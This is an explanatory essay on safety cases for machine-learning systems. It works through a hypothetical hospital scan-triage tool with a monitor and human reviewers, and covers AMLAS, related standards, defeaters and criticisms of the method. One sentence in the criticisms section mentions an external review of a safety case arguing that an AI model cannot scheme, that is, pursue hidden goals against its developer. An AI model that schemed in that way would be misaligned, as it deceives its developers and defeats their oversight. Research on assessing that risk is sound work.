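A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for one stated use, with evidence for each step. Without one, a hospital can have a model card, a test report and an outside audit and still not know whether the system is safe enough to use. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the practice to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Safety cases are now common in the rail, nuclear and defence industries.

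### The structure of the argument

Suppose a group of hospitals uses a tool to sort 100,000 head scans a year into urgent and routine (all numbers in this example are invented). Radiologists read urgent scans at once and routine ones days later. The tool makes 2,000 harmful errors a year, each time putting an urgent scan in the routine pile. A monitor checks that pile and catches 60% of the errors, leaving 800. A human reviewer then looks briefly at the scans still in the routine pile.

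The top claim might be that the tool is safe enough to sort adults' scans from scanner types A and B at hospitals where a reviewer checks the routine pile. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that such a claim is meaningful only if the developer defines a failure, states the operating conditions and documents the evidence. Here a failure is an urgent scan that nobody moves out of the routine pile. Staff who sort scans by hand make this mistake 500 times a year, so the hospitals define "safe enough" as fewer than 500 failures a year.

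Beneath the top claim, the developer lists the hazards, with a safeguard for each:

| Hazard | Safeguard | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool puts an urgent scan in the routine pile | Monitor, then reviewer | A test of both on the tool's real errors | They miss the same scans |
| A new scanner produces unfamiliar images | The tool refuses scans from unlisted scanners | It refused all 300 in a test | An update changes the images but not the scanner's name |
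| The urgent pile grows too long | Extra radiologists on call | Waiting times during a limited release | The release took place in a quiet season |
| The tool stops working | Staff sort scans by hand | Drills with the tool switched off | The hospitals have since cut those staff |

The last column contains defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Hawkins distinguishes two kinds. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as the tool accepting a scan from an unlisted scanner. An undercutting challenge shows only that the evidence doesn't support the claim, for example because waiting times were tested in a quiet season.

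### AMLAS and two related standards

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, produces the part of the argument that concerns the ML component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

| Stage | What happens for the scan tool |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Engineers decide how much of the system's safety depends on the tool, given the monitor and the reviewer |
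| 2. Safety requirements | They turn this into measurable targets, such as the share of urgent scans the tool may miss on each type of scanner |
| 3. Data | They specify the scans they need and collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Learning | Developers train the model and test it on the internal set |
| 5. Verification | People independent of the developers check each target on the verification set |
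| 6. Deployment | Engineers connect the tool to the hospitals' systems, test it there and monitor whether their assumptions still hold |

Each stage ends with a template for that part of the argument, which the team fills in with its own evidence. If a stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one. For example, if the tool misses too many scans from one scanner, the team may need to collect more of them or have experts label them again. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which the same eye-disease model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements about labels by discussion instead of by majority vote.

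*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the full AMLAS process to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence. AMLAS mainly addresses models that learn from labelled examples before release, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error.

UL 4600 has a wider scope than AMLAS because its safety case covers an entire autonomous product, including design decisions, risk assessments and tests. A maker of driverless cars could use UL 4600 for the whole car and AMLAS for the pedestrian detector. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies only to production road vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems that a carmaker can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

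AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct. It could support the claim that the scan tool makes no more than 2,000 harmful errors a year, but the top claim also depends on how many of those errors get past the monitor and the reviewer.

### The measurement that decides the case

Before the hospitals installed the monitor, they tested the reviewers on a sample of the tool's errors, and the reviewers caught half. If they also catch half of the 800 errors that the monitor misses, 400 remain and the top claim is true.

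But the monitor may remove the errors that are easiest to spot. Suppose the reviewers can catch 70% of the 1,200 errors that the monitor catches (840) but only 20% of the 800 that it misses (160). They can then catch 1,000 of all 2,000 errors, so the earlier test result of half was correct. But in deployment they see only the 800 errors that the monitor misses, and they leave 640 of those uncaught, so the top claim is false.

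The hospitals therefore need to know what share of the monitor's missed errors the reviewers catch. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes the same point about AI assistants: a person and an AI working together fail only when both miss the same hazard. If the person finds 80% of hazards and the AI finds 70%, the share that both miss could be anything from 0% to 20%. It is 6% if they fail independently, but nobody should assume independence here, just as with redundant models.

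The hospitals can measure the reviewers' catch rate by recording what reviewers decide in ordinary work and having specialists promptly re-read a random sample of scans without seeing those decisions. About 1 scan in 125 contains an error that the monitor missed, so the specialists would need to re-read about 6,250 scans to find 50 such errors. If the reviewers caught 10 of the 50, the 95% interval for their catch rate would run from 10% to 34%. Between 530 and 720 errors would then remain each year, so the hospitals should reject the top claim.

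### Choosing what to improve

Suppose the developer can afford one improvement. It could do more testing and repair the faults it finds, which it expects to remove 20% of the tool's errors. It could buy a monitor that catches 70% of errors instead of 60%. Or it could show reviewers explanations, which it hopes will raise their catch rate by 15 percentage points. These are the errors that would remain each year:

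| Improvement | If reviewers now catch 50% of what the monitor misses | If they catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 640 |
| More testing and repairs | 320 | 512 |
| Better monitor | 300 | 480 |
| Explanations | 280 | 520 |

Explanations are the best choice in the first column and the worst in the second. Weak reviewers miss most errors, so it helps more to stop errors before they reach review. The better monitor beats explanations whenever the reviewers' current catch rate is below 40%. The measured interval for that rate ends at 34%, so the sample of 50 errors is large enough to choose the monitor over explanations.

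The hoped-for gain of 15 points is also optimistic. In the experiment with biased models, heatmaps produced an uncertain gain of 2.3 points, and a gain of that size would prevent fewer than 20 errors a year.

The figure of 480 depends on reviewers still catching 20% of what the new monitor misses. If the new monitor catches mostly errors that the reviewers were already catching, up to 600 could remain. The developer can check this before buying by running the new monitor on the same 50 errors. If the 20% assumption holds, it should catch about 10 of the 40 that both the old monitor and the reviewers missed. Repairs to the tool need the same check, because removing errors that the monitor already catches does not reduce harm.

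Even 480 errors is too close to the limit of 500, because the uncertainty in the reviewers' catch rate alone means the total could be anywhere from about 400 to 540. With both the repairs and the better monitor, about 384 errors would remain, or 432 if the reviewers catch only 10%. The hospitals could accept either figure if the other estimates are correct.

Larger safety cases have many uncertain numbers, and the most important one may be hard to spot. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) assigns a level of confidence to each part of an argument and calculates where more confidence would most strengthen the top claim. The result is only as reliable as those confidence levels, which are often a matter of judgement.

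### Component failure rates and system safety

The National Academies' 2025 study concluded that current ML components fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems because they rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, so they can't guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. The study recommends having a separate team specify and collect the test data.

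A detector of unfamiliar inputs may work well on the unusual examples that developers collected, but nobody can check before release whether those resemble the ones that will appear in use. In the scan tool's safety case, this doubt would remain an open defeater, and the hospitals would need a plan for finding unfamiliar scans after release.

The study's conclusion is an expert judgement about components. A system can still be safer than the alternative if the rest of its design makes up for the components' errors, as Waymo's crash record suggests.

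Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that component failure rates can't be used to measure a system's safety. Engineers can measure how often a valve breaks because hardware parts fail at random. Software failures are systematic, which means they come from the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. The scan tool's 2% error rate therefore applies to one mix of scans and could be very different at another hospital. Khlaaf recommends defining the operating conditions before looking for hazards within them. Aviation regulators similarly approve a particular aircraft design instead of vehicles in general.

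Harm can also occur when no component fails, as with the chemical reactor that Leveson described. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that selected American patients for extra care by using healthcare costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A test of how well it predicted costs would not have revealed this. Kroll and colleagues also warn that multiplying the failure probabilities of components gives a false sense of control. The figure of 400 remaining errors came from that kind of multiplication.

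Even the measured figure of 640 could become wrong without any change to the software. If managers see the monitor working well and give reviewers half as much time per scan, the reviewers will probably catch fewer errors. The safety case should therefore include a claim that reviewers' workload stays within a set limit, and the figure should be measured again if the workload exceeds it. Component rates are still useful for deciding what to improve, as in the table above, but the evidence for the top claim should come from measuring the whole process in use.

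### Criticisms and replies

Nancy Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases, examined them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). One objection is that confirmation bias tends to lead people who set out to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is. For example, the scan tool's developer could honestly report that reviewers catch half of all errors without ever asking about the errors the monitor misses.

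Hawkins replies that authors should stop after each level of the argument and look for challenges before continuing. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) would require every case to include a documented search for defeaters. It also describes a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. Someone writing a countercase for the scan tool would soon suggest that the reviewers and the monitor miss the same scans, and would ask for the missing measurement.

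A developer can still list weak objections and refute them, so somebody independent should look for others. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply by a former British offshore regulator, says that rigorous challenge by the regulator serves this purpose in Britain and Australia. *Assurance 2.0* agrees that outside reviewers are a good defence but notes that they mostly arrive near the end. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes important gaps that reviewers found in the case that an AI model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developer's wishes. The reviewers attributed these gaps to the state of the field more than to Google DeepMind in particular.

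Another objection is that developers often write the safety case too late to influence the design. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. But he concluded that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. His findings therefore support preparing safety cases early and well more than they support abandoning them. If the scan tool's developer had drafted the argument before choosing a monitor, it could have compared monitors by how many of the reviewers' misses each one caught.

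Finally, evidence can become outdated when the system changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that AI models can change without notice, and their risks change with them. Suppose an update reduces the scan tool's errors from 2,000 to 1,800, but the new errors look different and the original monitor catches only 45% of them, missing 990. If reviewers still catch 20% of those, 792 errors remain, compared with 640 before the update, even though the tool has improved. AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. To make this practical, a safety case should record which software version each piece of evidence came from, so that the developer knows which tests to repeat.

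### Whether safety cases improve safety

Supporters and critics of safety cases agree that the evidence for their value is thin. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, call it "poor" in *Safety Cases*. The main study of effectiveness they found relied on earlier literature and interviews. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) also considers the question unresolved, partly because the process varies so much between industries. Major accidents are too rare to compare easily, and companies seldom share their safety cases.

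Leveson wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that North Sea data don't support her claim. He cites a 2003 review for the British regulator, which found good support for the view that safety cases helped offshore companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before.

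A study of British hospitals found a similar benefit. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 143 interviews and 13 safety cases for processes such as prescribing medicines. The teams typically identified 22 hazards each, and one found 99 ways its process could fail. Some of these hazards had previously gone unnoticed. But no team could show convincingly that its process was safe, often because the remaining problems, such as staff shortages, were beyond its control. No regulator had asked for these safety cases, so managers had less reason to act on them. The study also lacked the data to tell whether patients became safer.

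The best-supported benefit is therefore that writing a safety case helps people find hazards. Other methods do this too, and Habli and colleagues argue that researchers should compare safety cases with the alternatives. Researchers could, for example, plant known hazards in a design, much as they plant faults to test explanation tools. They could then give teams equal time and compare how many of the hazards they find with a safety case and with a conventional hazard analysis.
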